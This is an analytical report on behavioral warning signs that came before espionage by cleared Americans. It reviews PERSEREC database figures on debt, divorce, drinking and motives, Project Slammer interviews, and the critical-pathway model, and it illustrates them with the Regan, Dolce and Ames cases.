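# Behavioral warning signs before espionage: what US cases show

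## What counts as a warning sign, and where does the evidence come from?

Classic espionage is passing controlled national security information, usually classified, to a foreign government. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, counted 209 US citizens who had committed it, attempted it or committed a closely related offense since 1947. Most were insiders, people with authorized access to an organization's information, systems or premises. They are a tiny fraction of the millions of Americans who had similar access over the same decades.

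Since the mid-1980s, researchers working for the US Defense Department have studied people who committed espionage to learn what was going wrong in their lives and what colleagues could have seen. The research centers on warning signs, also called indicators, which are observable facts or behaviors that researchers or security officials believe make it more likely that a person will betray, or is already betraying, their organization. Some official lists include personal circumstances, such as having relatives abroad. Others include only behavior that a coworker, supervisor or family member could notice.

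### The main terms

A security clearance is the government's permission to see classified information up to a stated level, such as Secret or Top Secret. Before granting one, officials investigate the applicant's background and weigh what they find against 13 guidelines on subjects including debt, alcohol, drugs, criminal conduct and foreign ties. The applicant also signs an agreement not to disclose the classified information. A cleared employee may be a civil servant, a service member or a contractor. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008), an earlier report in the same series, found that 126 of the 173 offenders then on record had signed such an agreement. Many of the others used the access of a spouse or friend, or stole documents.

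A volunteer offers to spy without being asked. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, volunteered in 1985 by mailing an offer to the home of a Soviet embassy official. A recruit agrees to spy after being approached by someone, such as a foreign intelligence officer, a friend or a relative. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947–2001*, classed 94 people as volunteers and 54 as recruits. Either may have a handler, who directs the spy and receives the information.

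A predisposition is a lasting trait, condition, history or relationship that someone brings to the job. A stressor is an event that demands adjustment, such as a divorce, a demotion or a new debt. The psychologist Eric Shaw and his colleagues, whose work Herbig reviews in an appendix to the 2017 report, also include welcome events such as marriage, graduation and promotion. Concerning behavior is conduct visible to others that breaks rules or norms, such as a security violation, an outburst or an unreported contact with a foreign official.

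A trigger is the final event that turns a long-running crisis into a decision to spy. Herbig takes this account from the researcher T. J. Thompson and gives the example of someone going through an expensive divorce who has thought about selling secrets but resisted for months. Then another lawyer's bill arrives, and the person goes ahead with the plan.

The two Herbig reports use "trigger" differently, which affects comparisons of their figures. The 2008 report counted a range of life events in roughly the six to eight months before the attempt, including a new engagement or a move to another town. The 2017 report counted only events that seemed to have set off the spying, and put other troubles from the preceding six months under a separate heading.

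### Before, during and in hindsight

The usefulness of a warning sign depends on when it appears. Debt, a failing marriage or a grievance at work may be present before any spying begins. Only early signs like these could help an employer prevent the crime, but they are also the most ordinary.

Other signs arise from the spying itself. Under the US Army's 2010 reporting rules, which Herbig quotes, soldiers are to report colleagues who have unreported contact with foreign officials outside their duties, who try to obtain information they have no need to know, or who show wealth with no logical source of income. These signs point more directly to espionage than a divorce does, but a coworker may not see one until after the first documents have been taken.

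Unexplained affluence is the best-documented sign of this later kind. The 2017 report records it for 44 of the 209 offenders (21 percent). Other people described 23 of the 44 as spending beyond their means, and the other 21 had bought a house, a vehicle or both. The sign can only appear if someone pays the spy, and 68 percent of offenders who began in 1990 or later received nothing. Some of those acted from belief and refused money, and others never got far enough to earn any. Herbig and Wiskoff found that the authorities had intercepted 39 of 150 people before they passed anything.

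A marked change in behavior can come before or after a person starts spying. In Herbig's 2017 figures, seven people changed radically only before they began, nine changed both before and during, and 13 changed only once they were spying. Counting all 29 as people who "showed signs" would overstate how many could have been noticed before they began spying.

Some signs are visible only in hindsight. A trigger is almost by definition one of these, because nobody can identify an event as the last one before the act until the act has taken place. The case of Brian Regan includes different kinds of sign. Regan was an Air Force analyst at the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that runs US spy satellites. Herbig describes how he began searching Intelink, a classified network shared by several agencies, every day for material to sell, while running up more than $50,000 in credit card debt.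 A credit check could have found the debt, and an audit of his searches might have raised questions, although analysts also search such networks as part of their job.

Regan described his resentment at the small pension he expected after 20 years of service in letters he drafted to Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi, in which he asked for $13 million. He meant only these prospective buyers to read them. Regan retired from the Air Force, returned to the same office as a contractor, and received a renewed clearance on August 1, 2001. He resumed his searches that morning. Agents arrested him three weeks later as he boarded a flight to Switzerland, and in 2003 the FBI dug up some 20,000 pages that he had buried in state parks. The officials who renewed his clearance knew only part of this story, which looks full of warnings when set out in order.

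### PERSEREC and its database

Most of the public figures on American spies come from one organization, the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, or PERSEREC. The case of John Walker led to its creation. Walker, a Navy radioman who had worked with coded communications, spied for about 20 years and built a ring of helpers. He was caught in 1985, when the authorities arrested eleven Americans for spying. A commission under General Richard Stilwell then reviewed Defense Department security, found very little research to guide it, and recommended that the department start some. PERSEREC opened in 1986.

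The center has kept a database of espionage offenders since 1987 and has published four unclassified reports from it. Suzanne Wood and Martin Wiskoff wrote the first, in 1992.

| Report | People | Main comparison | Change in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and Wiskoff, 1992 | 117 | Civilian with military, volunteer with recruit | First count, from 1945 |
| Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002 | 150 | Similar traits, with more on change over time | Start moved to 1947; World War II cases moved to a separate file; new items on life events and affluence |
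| Herbig, 2008 | 173 | Three periods, by the year spying began | Room for people charged only as unregistered foreign agents |
| Herbig, 2017 | 209 | The same three periods, extended to 2015 | Fuller treatment of leaks, export violations and economic espionage |

The three periods, or cohorts, are 1947 to 1979 (68 people in the 2017 report), 1980 to 1989 (74) and 1990 to 2015 (67). Herbig sorts people by the year they began spying rather than the year of arrest because she reasons that the times a person lives in help shape the decision to spy. She separates the 1980s from the rest of the Cold War because so many people started then, many of them young servicemen who failed at their first attempt. Three-quarters of the interceptions in the 2002 report date from that decade.

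The database includes people convicted of espionage, as well as those who defected or died before trial, received immunity, or pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, provided there was clear evidence that they had spied or tried to. Of the 150 people in 2002, 114 had been convicted of or had admitted to an espionage offense, and the other 36 met one of the other criteria. The mix of cases has since widened. Classic espionage accounts for 94 and 95 percent of the first two cohorts but only 78 percent of the third, which includes more leakers (people who disclose classified information to the press, a publisher or an online audience instead of a foreign service). A difference between the 1980s and later years may therefore reflect a change in whom the database counts as a spy.

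It may also reflect a change in which spies were prosecuted. A secret 1954 agreement let the CIA alone decide whether to refer an employee accused of a crime to the Justice Department. President Ford ended that arrangement in 1976, and the Carter administration then chose to prosecute spies openly. In 1978 Congress set up a special court to approve surveillance, and in 1980 it passed a law to protect secrets during trials. Herbig and Wiskoff attribute a threefold rise in publicly known cases during the 1980s partly to these changes. The publicly known cases do not include spies whom the government quietly dismissed, turned into double agents or never caught.

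As of June 2025, PERSEREC's *Selected Reports* page listed no fifth report in the series, so the 2017 figures were the series' latest there. Judging by its title, the closest follow-up on the page is a March 2019 study of "resource exfiltration" in Defense Department cases from 1985 to 2017. The page is only a selection, and its newest entry dates from September 2024, so a fifth report could have come out in 2025 or 2026.

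### How a life becomes a row of data

PERSEREC's coders worked mainly from newspapers, magazines, biographies and published collections of cases. They looked for some missing facts in the classified files of several agencies, but kept the database almost entirely unclassified so that PERSEREC could publish from it. Several people coded the cases over the years, using a codebook. They recorded details that can change, such as marital status or employer, as they were when the spying began.

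Coders marked someone as a heavy drinker, a drug user or a person with foreign relatives only if a source said so definitely. Where the sources were silent, coders were supposed to enter "unknown". Herbig says that silence about a behavior gives no ground for claiming it was absent. She expects the data to undercount such problems, and says that most of the information on personal crises is missing. The finding that a third of offenders had gone through a recent crisis therefore includes only the crises that sources recorded.

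These figures don't separate people who lacked a given warning sign from people for whom the sources don't mention it. The 2002 report lists 66 people as having foreign attachments and groups the other 84 as "no or unknown". The 2017 percentages for crises and affluence are based on all 209 people, including those for whom the sources give no information either way. The 21 percent with unexplained affluence are the people whose affluence was reported in print, so the true share could be much higher.

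Even basic biographical facts are sometimes missing. In the 2017 report, the level of education is unknown for 27 of the 67 people who began spying in 1990 or later. More is missing for obscure spies, because reporters investigate the lives of those who did great damage and give the others a few paragraphs. Press coverage alone might therefore make the most harmful spies seem to have had the most troubled lives.

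These accounts may also overstate the warning signs. Most date from after the arrest, when neighbors and coworkers already know what the person is accused of, and an old quarrel or a new car can seem more significant than it did before. Several items in the database, including debt, greed and changed behavior, depend on such accounts.

Some of the missing detail is probably in government files. PERSEREC produced a companion to the 2008 report, in which Lynn Fischer and John Leather reviewed espionage indicators in sources classified Secret. The companion is also classified, so outside readers cannot check whether the fuller files would change the report's findings.

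### Asking the spies: Project Slammer

Some evidence comes from interviews with offenders rather than from press files. Between 1983 and 1998, interviewers for Project Slammer, a joint study by several US agencies, spoke with convicted spies, often in prison, and with some of their friends, relatives and coworkers. They worked from a long list of questions about personality and circumstances, and gave many of the spies psychological tests.

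Herbig and Wiskoff severely criticize the results. The researchers asked subjects different questions, and different numbers of them, under varying interview conditions, and never defined their terms rigorously. These faults are serious. If one prisoner is asked about his marriage and another isn't, for example, there is no way to tell how common marital trouble was between them. The project was suspended by the time Herbig and Wiskoff wrote, and their criticism appears in a review that argues for the value of their own database.

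Interviews can in principle reveal things that newspapers don't report, such as how long someone thought about spying before acting, or what happened the week before. Herbig herself writes that interviewing each offender with a tested set of questions would be the preferred way to study timing and motive. But the press files are broader, covering 209 people across seven decades, many of them dead, abroad or unwilling to talk.

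Interviews with caught spies have their own weakness, because the spy has had years to think about his answers. Earl Pitts, an FBI agent in New York, spied for the KGB from 1987 and took about $200,000. He later told a reporter that he had been enraged by how the bureau treated him and had wanted to hurt it. Herbig accepts that his anger was real but finds it tied to his need for money, and she warns that caught spies tend to reinterpret their past intentions. She puts more trust in evidence from the time of the crime. For some offenders no such evidence exists, so researchers can code only the explanation they gave afterwards.

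The two bodies of evidence are also less independent than they look. According to Herbig, the idea that a personal crisis precedes the decision to spy came from studies based on interviews with offenders. PERSEREC's coders then searched the press files for such crises. Agreement between the two sources gives the idea some support, but the coders knew what they were looking for, and neither source covers cleared employees who had the same troubles and never spied.

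## What was happening in spies' lives before they began?

Debt is the most common problem in PERSEREC's files. Of the 209 offenders in the 2017 report, 68 (33 percent) were reportedly struggling with it in the six months before they began spying. Each kind of family trouble was much less common: 20 people had marital problems, 20 had started an affair, and 19 had separated or divorced. Herbig's table of these figures also covers events that seem to have triggered the spying and some behavior that appeared only later.

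| Timing | Event or behavior in the sources | People | % of 209 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Separation or divorce | 5 | 2 |
| Trigger | Immediate financial crisis | 16 | 8 |
| Trigger | Threat to self or family | 2 | 1 |
| Trigger | Conflict with another person or at work | 16 | 8 |
| Six months before | Separation or divorce (includes the 5 above) | 19 | 9 |
| Six months before | Death of a relative or close friend | 7 | 3 |
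| Six months before | Diagnosis of a terminal illness | 5 | 2 |
| Six months before | Living apart from a partner | 8 | 4 |
| Six months before | Marital problems | 20 | 10 |
| Six months before | New engagement or marriage | 11 | 5 |
| Six months before | New partner | 10 | 5 |
| Six months before | New extramarital affair | 20 | 10 |
| Six months before | Move to another place | 13 | 6 |
| Six months before | Financial irresponsibility | 22 | 11 |
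| Six months before | Trouble with debt | 68 | 33 |
| Six months before | Greed, or wanting money | 36 | 17 |
| Before only | Radical change in behavior | 7 | 3 |
| Before and during | Radical change in behavior | 9 | 4 |
| During only | Radical change in behavior | 13 | 6 |
| During | Unexplained affluence, all kinds | 44 | 21 |
| During | Spending beyond means, no large purchase | 23 | 11 |
| During | New house only | 1 | under 1 |
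| During | New vehicle only | 2 | under 1 |
| During | Spending and a new house | 5 | 2 |
| During | Spending and a new vehicle | 8 | 4 |
| During | Spending, a new house and a new vehicle | 5 | 2 |

One person can appear in several rows, so the rows cannot be added together. Someone who had marital problems, a separation, a new partner, a move and a debt within the same six months would appear five times. Herbig gives no total for people who had at least one of these troubles. In the 2002 report, however, Herbig and Wiskoff found that about a quarter of the 150 spies then on record had gone through a personal crisis, such as a divorce, a death or a failed love affair, in the months before they decided to spy.

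The four trigger rows hold 39 entries between them. Coders therefore identified a trigger for at most 39 people, fewer than one in five.

Radical changes in behavior are rarer still in the public record, which describes them in only 16 people, or about 8 percent, before they began spying.

The table also combines cases from seven decades. More than half of those who began in the 1980s were under 30, while half of those who began in 1990 or later were at least 40. Among those whose marital status is known, 6 percent of the first cohort had separated or divorced by the time they began, compared with 15 percent of the most recent one. A debt or divorce probably meant something different to a young sailor in 1984 than to a middle-aged contractor in 2010, but the table doesn't separate such cases.

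### Why the true figures are probably higher

These counts are minimums, mainly because the sources lack information about so many people, and the true numbers could be much higher. For example, if the sources covered the finances of only half the 209 offenders, the 68 people with debt trouble would be about 65 percent of those whose finances were described, compared with 33 percent of all offenders.

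Another reason, Herbig adds, is that six of the items, including debt and greed, depend on what other people reported, and earlier PERSEREC research had found that people resist reporting on others. A coworker who kept quiet at the time may never have spoken to a journalist either.

The six-month limit also excludes some troubles, such as a bereavement or a breakdown a year before the spying began. A marriage that had been failing for years may count if it was still failing when the spying began.

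Some kinds of trouble are also easier to find than others, since debts and divorces leave credit records and court papers, while an unhappy marriage may leave no record. This may be part of the reason debt appears more often than the other items.

### From a crisis to a decision

Herbig interprets these events using Thompson's two-stage account, in which a crisis builds over months until a trigger sets off the spying. In *The Psychology of Espionage*, Charney (2014) identifies Thompson as a CIA research psychologist.

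In Thompson's divorce example, the last lawyer's bill matters because of when it arrives, and it may be no larger than the earlier ones. A list of triggering events would therefore be of little use to a security officer. The crisis lasts longer than the triggering event, and other people have more chance of noticing it.

The same kind of event can trigger spying in one case and be part of the background crisis in another. Nineteen people had separated or divorced in the six months before they began spying. Coders judged that the break itself triggered the spying in five of these cases and was part of the background in the other 14.

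Herbig writes that many cases fit this two-stage pattern. But her table lists a trigger for fewer than a fifth of offenders, so the files can't show how common the pattern is.

Project Slammer's researchers reached a similar conclusion after interviewing 30 offenders, according to Fischer's *Espionage*, an article for the Defense Department's Security Institute. In case after case, they found that someone already psychologically vulnerable had faced great emotional pain, frustration or anger after starting a sensitive job, and had turned to espionage in desperation. The crises varied widely. Several offenders faced mounting debts and bankruptcy, some craved professional recognition, and one, who hid his homosexuality, bitterly resented military policy.

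None of the 30 had taken a position of trust intending to spy. Herbig and Wiskoff likewise concluded that very few people apply for access to classified information with that aim. If so, much of what matters happens after the first background investigation.

These accounts have the same weaknesses as all interviews with caught spies. Fischer also emphasizes that only a tiny fraction of people under severe stress would even consider espionage as a remedy.

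### Thomas Dolce

Thomas Dolce, a civilian Army employee convicted of espionage, connected his spying with illness and death in his family. Shaw and Sellers use him as their example of family tragedy as a stressor in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, a 2015 article in the CIA's journal. They quote him as saying that he had been "a real mess for about three years", that his mother had died very suddenly, and that his wife was diagnosed with cancer about a year later. His wife died after about three years of illness, and he did most of his spying during that time.

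Fischer prints a longer version of the statement, in which the order of events is less clear. Dolce was "a real mess" for three years. He saw a psychiatrist on and off, took heavy medication, and stayed in the psychiatric wing of a general hospital three or four times. The spying began roughly two years later. His mother died shortly before or after it began; Dolce said he wasn't sure which.

The shortened quotation leaves out the earlier treatment and his uncertainty, so it reads as though grief made him a mess and the spying followed. The full version does not establish that any bereavement came before his first act of espionage. His wife was diagnosed well after that act, so her illness may help explain why he continued but cannot explain why he started.

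Dolce would also be hard to place in Herbig's table. A death in the family counts only if it happened before the spying began. His wife's cancer diagnosis came too late to count, and the psychiatric treatment probably came too early. A coder who relied strictly on Dolce's own account might have had nothing to enter, even though he went through a breakdown, a sudden death in the family and his wife's fatal cancer within several years.

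Dolce's explanation may still be true. He said he had recognized the effect of his mother's death only in the previous year, and people often understand a bad period better afterwards. But if he could not say whether the death or the crime came first, a researcher is unlikely to be able to establish the order from newspapers.

### Trouble at work

Shaw and Sellers report much higher figures for trouble at work. In one analysis, 78 percent of insiders had experienced at least one negative event at work, such as a poor performance review, a stressful working environment or a problem with colleagues, before they communicated with a foreign government. By the time they gave it controlled or classified information, 92 percent had. Shaw and Sellers count events like these among the stressors in their four-part model of how an insider comes to commit a hostile act.

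Both figures come from an unpublished 2010 manuscript by Rhiannon Weaver of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Weaver used the DIA/CERT insider threat database, named after the Defense Intelligence Agency and a security program at the institute, and called the analysis "preliminary" in its title. Shaw and Sellers don't give the number of cases behind the percentages, so 78 percent could mean 18 people out of 23 or several hundred people.

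The 92 percent figure uses the later cut-off, when the spy hands something over, which normally happens after first contact. Some of the people it counts may therefore have had their first bad review or quarrel after they had already approached a foreign government. Such an event might have pushed them to go through with it, but it did not lead them to make the approach.

Herbig's table lists a personal or job-related conflict as the trigger for only 16 people, or 8 percent, but it measures something different from these figures. Herbig's coders looked for one event that set off the spying, while Weaver's analysis, as Shaw and Sellers describe it, counted any earlier negative work event, and they mention no time limit. Most people who work somewhere for ten years could probably name such an event. The 78 percent figure is therefore good evidence that spies usually had some trouble at work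 beforehand, but not that the trouble was unusual or that it caused the espionage.

### Drinking

The evidence on alcohol is contradictory. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 of whom had problems with alcohol. Eleven were heavy drinkers, seven had convictions for driving while intoxicated, and 16 reported a family history of alcoholism. Nine said their drinking increased while they were spying.

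The groups overlap but describe different things. A family history of drinking problems does not mean that a spy had one, and drinking that increased during the espionage may be a result of it. *Psychology of Espionage*, an article published by the CIA, describes the constant concealment of a double life as draining and stressful for some spies, though exciting for others. Heavy drinking and driving convictions could be useful signs beforehand, but Shaw and Sellers do not date them in their summary. They call their source a 2010 study, but their notes cite a 2010 desk reference for officials who decide on clearances, so the research may be older.

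PERSEREC's first report, as Fischer summarizes it, recorded drug or alcohol abuse for 39 of 117 offenders, or one-third, far below the 20 of 24 in the smaller group. Part of the gap may come from the method, since a researcher who examines a small group closely will learn about drinking that no newspaper mentioned. The smaller group may also have been unusual.

PERSEREC also found substance abuse more often among offenders whom authorities intercepted before any information was lost. Abuse may have made them more careless or easier to catch. If so, a sample of caught spies will overstate how common substance abuse is among all spies.

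The Slammer researchers also found a good deal of heavy drinking and drug use among offenders, but disagreed on timing. They said it was not typical while these people held a position of trust, and might have come before or after. If they were right, supervisors would often have had no such behavior to notice. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, is a clear exception. He had a long record of alcohol-related violations from both before and after he joined the agency.

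### What the spies wanted

A crisis explains why someone was under pressure, but not what that person hoped to get from spying. PERSEREC's coders recorded motives separately. They could assign several motives to one person and ranked them as primary, secondary or tertiary, which Herbig calls subjective.

In the best-known figures, money fell from 41 percent of motives in the first cohort and 45 percent in the second to 28 percent among those who began in 1990 or later. Divided loyalties, PERSEREC's term for putting another country or cause before the United States, rose to 22 percent. These percentages are shares of all the motives coders recorded, not shares of people. Each cell in the table below gives, in order, the number of people with a motive, its share of all motives in that cohort, and the share of people who had it.

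| Motive | 1947–1979 (68 people, 100 motives) | 1980–1989 (74 people, 129 motives) | 1990–2015 (67 people, 134 motives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 41; 41%; 60% | 58; 45%; 78% | 37; 28%; 55% |
| Divided loyalties | 17; 17%; 25% | 18; 14%; 24% | 30; 22%; 45% |
| Disgruntlement | 17; 17%; 25% | 22; 17%; 30% | 20; 15%; 30% |
| Ingratiation | 6; 6%; 9% | 12; 9%; 16% | 22; 16%; 33% |
| Coercion | 7; 7%; 10% | 2; 2%; 3% | 2; 2%; 3% |
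| Thrills | 10; 10%; 15% | 10; 8%; 14% | 5; 4%; 7% |
| Recognition or ego | 2; 2%; 3% | 7; 5%; 9% | 18; 13%; 27% |

The decline in money as a motive looks less steep when counting people rather than motives. More than half of the most recent cohort still spied at least partly for money. Money's share of all motives fell so far partly because coders recorded an average of two motives per person in this cohort, compared with about one and a half in the first. Only 22 of the 67 recent spies had a single motive, compared with 44 of the 68 who began before 1980. Recent spies may have had more complicated reasons, or the sources may have contained more detail about them.

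The ranking of motives can change as researchers add cases. When PERSEREC published its 2008 edition, The Washington Times (2008) reported that 17 of the 37 people who had spied since 1990 had acted solely or mainly from ideology or allegiance to a foreign power or cause, and only 10 from money. By 2017 the same period covered 67 people, and money led as the main motive, 25 to 24. Herbig attributes part of the rise in divided loyalties since the Cold War to the wider range of offenses that the database now covers.

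Across all three cohorts, 136 people had money among their motives, twice as many as had reported debt trouble. At least 32 of the 136 were described as neither indebted nor greedy. A credit check is likely to show that someone needs money, but unlikely to show that someone simply wants more of it.

Money can also matter as a sign of success. Ames first said that he had wanted $50,000 to pay his debts. In a later interview, he said the money had mattered because it showed that "Rick Ames was not a failure". Thompson also notes that people associate money with success and status, though he thinks some spies simply needed cash and could not wait for it. The psychiatrist David Charney interviewed three men who had spied for money, Earl Pitts, Robert Hanssen and Brian Regan, and concluded that the underlying motive is most often an intolerable sense of failure. Three interviews are a small basis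 for a general claim about spies, and Herbig presents it as one psychiatrist's view.

Disgruntlement is the motive most closely tied to trouble at work. Herbig defines it as a feeling of betrayal, disappointment or resentment, usually over treatment in a job. It was the only motive for 11 of the 209 people and the main one among several for another 16. It contributed to some degree for 59 people (28 percent). That is well below the 78 percent who had a bad event at work, as one would expect if many people go through such an event without becoming disgruntled.

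Disgruntlement is also more common among volunteers. In the first PERSEREC report, it made up 17 of the 94 motives recorded for volunteers, but only one of the 24 recorded for people recruited by family or friends. Someone with a grievance may not need anyone else to suggest spying.

The desire for recognition, which Herbig defines as wanting reward or acknowledgment for one's talents, was a motive for two people in the first cohort and 18 in the third. The reward may be a promotion, a better job, or the private satisfaction of being an expert whom a powerful person consults. Recognition was the sole or main motive for only two people in the whole database, so it mostly adds to other motives.

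Ingratiation, which means trying to win or keep someone's favor, has grown nearly as fast. Herbig gives examples of women who helped husbands or lovers spy, and of Nathaniel Nicholson, who helped his imprisoned father, the former CIA officer Harold Nicholson. In the first PERSEREC report, ingratiation accounted for 10 of the 24 motives recorded for people recruited by family or friends, more than money did. It was not recorded for anyone recruited by foreign intelligence services.

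These people fit the crisis account less easily. Michael Walker, whom his father John drew into the family spy ring, told interviewers in prison that his father had groomed him for years and taught him that breaking certain rules was acceptable. His explanation depends on that relationship, which began long before he had any secrets to pass on, and not on a debt, a divorce or a bad year at work.

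## How does the critical-pathway model explain the route to espionage?

The critical-pathway model, which Eric Shaw and his colleagues have been developing for about 20 years, places troubles such as debt, divorce and drinking in a single sequence instead of counting each separately. Someone brings certain weaknesses to a job, comes under stress, and starts to behave in ways that worry other people. The employer responds poorly, and the sequence ends in what Shaw and Sellers call a hostile act.

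The term covers leaks, sabotage and workplace killings as well as espionage. Shaw and Sellers describe three cases in full: Benedict Arnold, the American general who went over to the British in 1780; Chelsea Manning, who gave classified files to WikiLeaks; and Aaron Alexis, who attacked the Washington Navy Yard in 2013. Only Arnold was dealing with a foreign government. The phrase "critical path" comes from business and medicine, where analysts use it to find the most vulnerable points in a process.

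### The four parts

The pathway begins with predispositions, which Shaw and Sellers say include medical or psychiatric disorders that impair judgment, difficult personality traits, a history of breaking rules, ties to people with hostile or compromising interests, and travel that might reflect such ties. They cite Jonathan Pollard, a Navy intelligence analyst who spied for Israel, as an example of personality problems. Other children bullied him, he had trouble staying at schools and in jobs, and he lied compulsively to impress people. For rule-breaking, they cite John Walker, whom police arrested in 1955 for burglarizing a gas station. A judge let him choose between jail and military service. Risky ties can include relatives. Robert Hanssen said that two generations of police corruption in his family had "really lowered the bar" for him.

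Stressors may be personal, professional or financial. Shaw and Sellers accept that everyone experiences them, but argue that they most strongly affect people who already have one of these vulnerabilities.

Concerning behaviors include quarrels, misuse of computers, security violations, financial misconduct, addiction, risky contacts and unreported travel. Many of these also count as predispositions, depending on when they occur. A drinking problem is a predisposition before someone joins the organization and a concerning behavior once they work there. Shaw and Sellers report that 80 percent of the offenders in one study had already come to their organization's attention through lateness, arguments, security violations or similar conduct. They describe it as a study of insiders who misused computer systems, so the figure may not hold for spies, but their endnote points to Fischer's article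 on espionage instead.

The fourth part is the organization's own conduct. An employer may be inattentive, have no procedure for assessing risk, investigate badly, or make matters worse by dismissing someone abruptly. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer whose company fired him for monitoring executives' communications. Several years later he launched hacking attacks on the company, and after his capture he said he did it because security staff had humiliated him. They also acknowledge that managers often miss things for understandable reasons, because privacy rules and divisions between offices keep information from them.

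Most people then plan and prepare before they act. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of computer attacks on banks and other financial firms in which the planning was noticeable in 37 percent of cases. In 31 percent, a coworker, friend, relative or accomplice knew something specific about it.

### The four claims

Shaw and Sellers make four claims about how these parts work together:

- The risk of a hostile act rises as factors accumulate over time.
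- The factors appear in roughly the order given above.
- Very few employees in any organization show all of them.
- Even someone who shows all of them may leave the path, because of mitigating factors or because the organization steps in successfully.

They suggest that investigators could give points for each factor and compare a person's total with those of known offenders. They do not claim that such a score would predict espionage, and they say the science of assessing security risks is still at an early stage.

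They also state, much less cautiously, that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts," but cite no research for this claim. They add that only a small minority of people with the listed predispositions ever betray an organization, and only after further stress.

### Origins in a study of sabotage

The model took shape in *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage* (Band, Cappelli and colleagues, 2006), a study for PERSEREC that compared spies with people who sabotage their employers' computers. The six researchers included Shaw, Fischer and three specialists from a computer security program at Carnegie Mellon University. They used system dynamics, which maps how factors affect one another over time, to produce one model for sabotage, one for espionage and one for what the two have in common.

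The critical-pathway model is meant to explain what happens after an employer has vetted someone. Hanssen, for example, first spied in 1979, three years after his background investigation and six years before he mailed his offer to the Soviet official. Pollard began spying in 1984, five years after officials reinvestigated him.

The team made six observations. Most spies and saboteurs shared certain predispositions. In most cases, stressful events, including punishment by the employer, made the act more likely. Other people could often see concerning behavior before and during the act. Many insiders did things on computer systems that could have alerted the organization. Many organizations ignored rule violations or failed to detect them. Weak controls on access to buildings and computers made both espionage and sabotage easier.

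The 2015 model kept most of this and included the computer activity as one kind of concerning behavior. But it has no separate part for access. This is a serious gap in an account of espionage, because how much a troubled employee can betray depends on what they can reach and carry out of the building.

Band and colleagues concluded that sabotage and espionage are "variations on the same aberrant behavior". The comparison seems to suit angry employees best. The team defines saboteurs as people who mainly want to damage an organization or harm someone in it. Many spies mainly want money or have another loyalty. Herbig found that money and divided loyalties were more common motives than disgruntlement among offenders who began in 1990 or later. The model's developers agree that some spies have no grievance, but say they have rarely met a greedy or ideological insider who had not also become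 disgruntled at work. Herbig and the developers could both be right, since newspapers may miss a grievance that a psychologist would find. But a psychologist who expects a grievance may also find one too easily.

The 2006 models were descriptive. Band and colleagues built them mainly from patterns in the cases they examined, then checked them against cases of sabotage and espionage. Such a check can show that a model fits people who betrayed their employers, but not that it fits them better than it fits their coworkers. The researchers recognized this problem and recommended collecting base rates, which would show how common the same risk factors are among employees in general.

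### Aldrich Ames

Aldrich Ames is a useful test of the model because the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994) dates most of the important events in his career. Ames worked for the CIA for 31 years and spied for Moscow during the last nine. His spying led to the execution of ten Soviet sources of the CIA and FBI. The table lists the main events before he began spying and the part of the model each seems to fit.

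| Date | Event | Part of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood | His father, who also worked for the CIA, has a serious alcohol dependency | Predisposition |
| November 1961 | Ames and a friend, both drunk, take a liquor store's delivery bicycle | Predisposition |
| April 1962 | Police arrest him for intoxication, soon after he starts full-time at the CIA | Concerning behavior |
| 1972 | His superiors in Ankara judge him unsuited to field work | Stressor |
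| December 1973 | CIA security staff help him home, drunk, from a Christmas party | Concerning behavior |
| 1975 or 1976 | He leaves a briefcase of classified papers on a New York subway train and apparently receives only a verbal reprimand | Concerning behavior and poor response |
| 1981–1983 | In Mexico City he drinks heavily, has several affairs and does not report his relationship with a foreign citizen | Concerning behavior |
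| 1983 | The CIA gives him one counseling session, then puts him in charge of a Soviet counterintelligence branch | Poor response |
| October 1983 to early 1985 | He separates from his wife, begins a divorce and takes on debts | Stressor |
| April 16, 1985 | He delivers an offer to the Soviet Embassy in Washington | Hostile act |

Ames's case contains all four parts of the model, but the early evidence is mixed, and an assessor could have judged him well-adjusted or not depending on which file they read. The bicycle incident came to light only because Ames admitted it during his entrance polygraph. His background investigation ended in May 1962 and found nothing negative in police records, although police had arrested him the month before. A psychological assessment before his training as an operations officer rated him low on the qualities the job required and described him as something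 of a loner. His trainers then rated him a "strong" trainee, intelligent and mature.

His career did not decline steadily either. From 1976 to 1981 he handled two important Soviet sources in New York and received the best appraisals of his career, with top ratings in four of the five years. During the same posting he left Top Secret communications equipment unsecured.

The CIA's responses fit the model best. After the Christmas party in 1973 and another drunken incident a year later, security officers put memos in Ames's security file, but his supervisors apparently never learned of them. A supervisor in Mexico City asked headquarters to assess him for alcohol abuse, but this led only to a single conversation with a counselor, in which Ames denied having a problem. The medical office had not asked anyone else about his drinking, and his next supervisors did not hear about it. He never received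 an official reprimand during his career.

The agency missed a more specific chance when Ames decided to marry Rosario Casas, a Colombian diplomat whom one of his colleagues had recruited as a paid CIA source. The counterintelligence staff recommended moving him to a less sensitive job. The head of operations accepted the recommendation, but the committee found no record that anyone acted on it. Ames had also been late to report the relationship. He met her in late 1982, but the committee's account dates his first report to November 1983 in one place and April 1984 in another.

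Money was Ames's last stressor before he turned to espionage. In the separation agreement he took on $33,350 of existing debts and agreed to pay his wife a further $12,600. CIA investigators reported that he believed the settlement might bankrupt him. He later told the committee's chairman that he had owed perhaps $10,000 to $13,000, that "it was not a truly desperate situation", and that he had overreacted. He dated his first thoughts of espionage to the winter of 1984–85. Ames gave this explanation nine years later, after he had been caught, but it is close to what Shaw and Sellers would expect, since the pressure affected him more because of the kind of person he was.

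Other factors that mattered in Ames's case do not clearly fit any of the model's four parts. His job gave him the names of the CIA's Soviet sources, and his superiors had approved his meetings with Soviet diplomats. The CIA no longer examined packages employees took out of headquarters, so in June 1985 he could carry out five to seven pounds of secret messages in plastic bags. Ames also said he might not have started if he had known he would face a polygraph test the following year.

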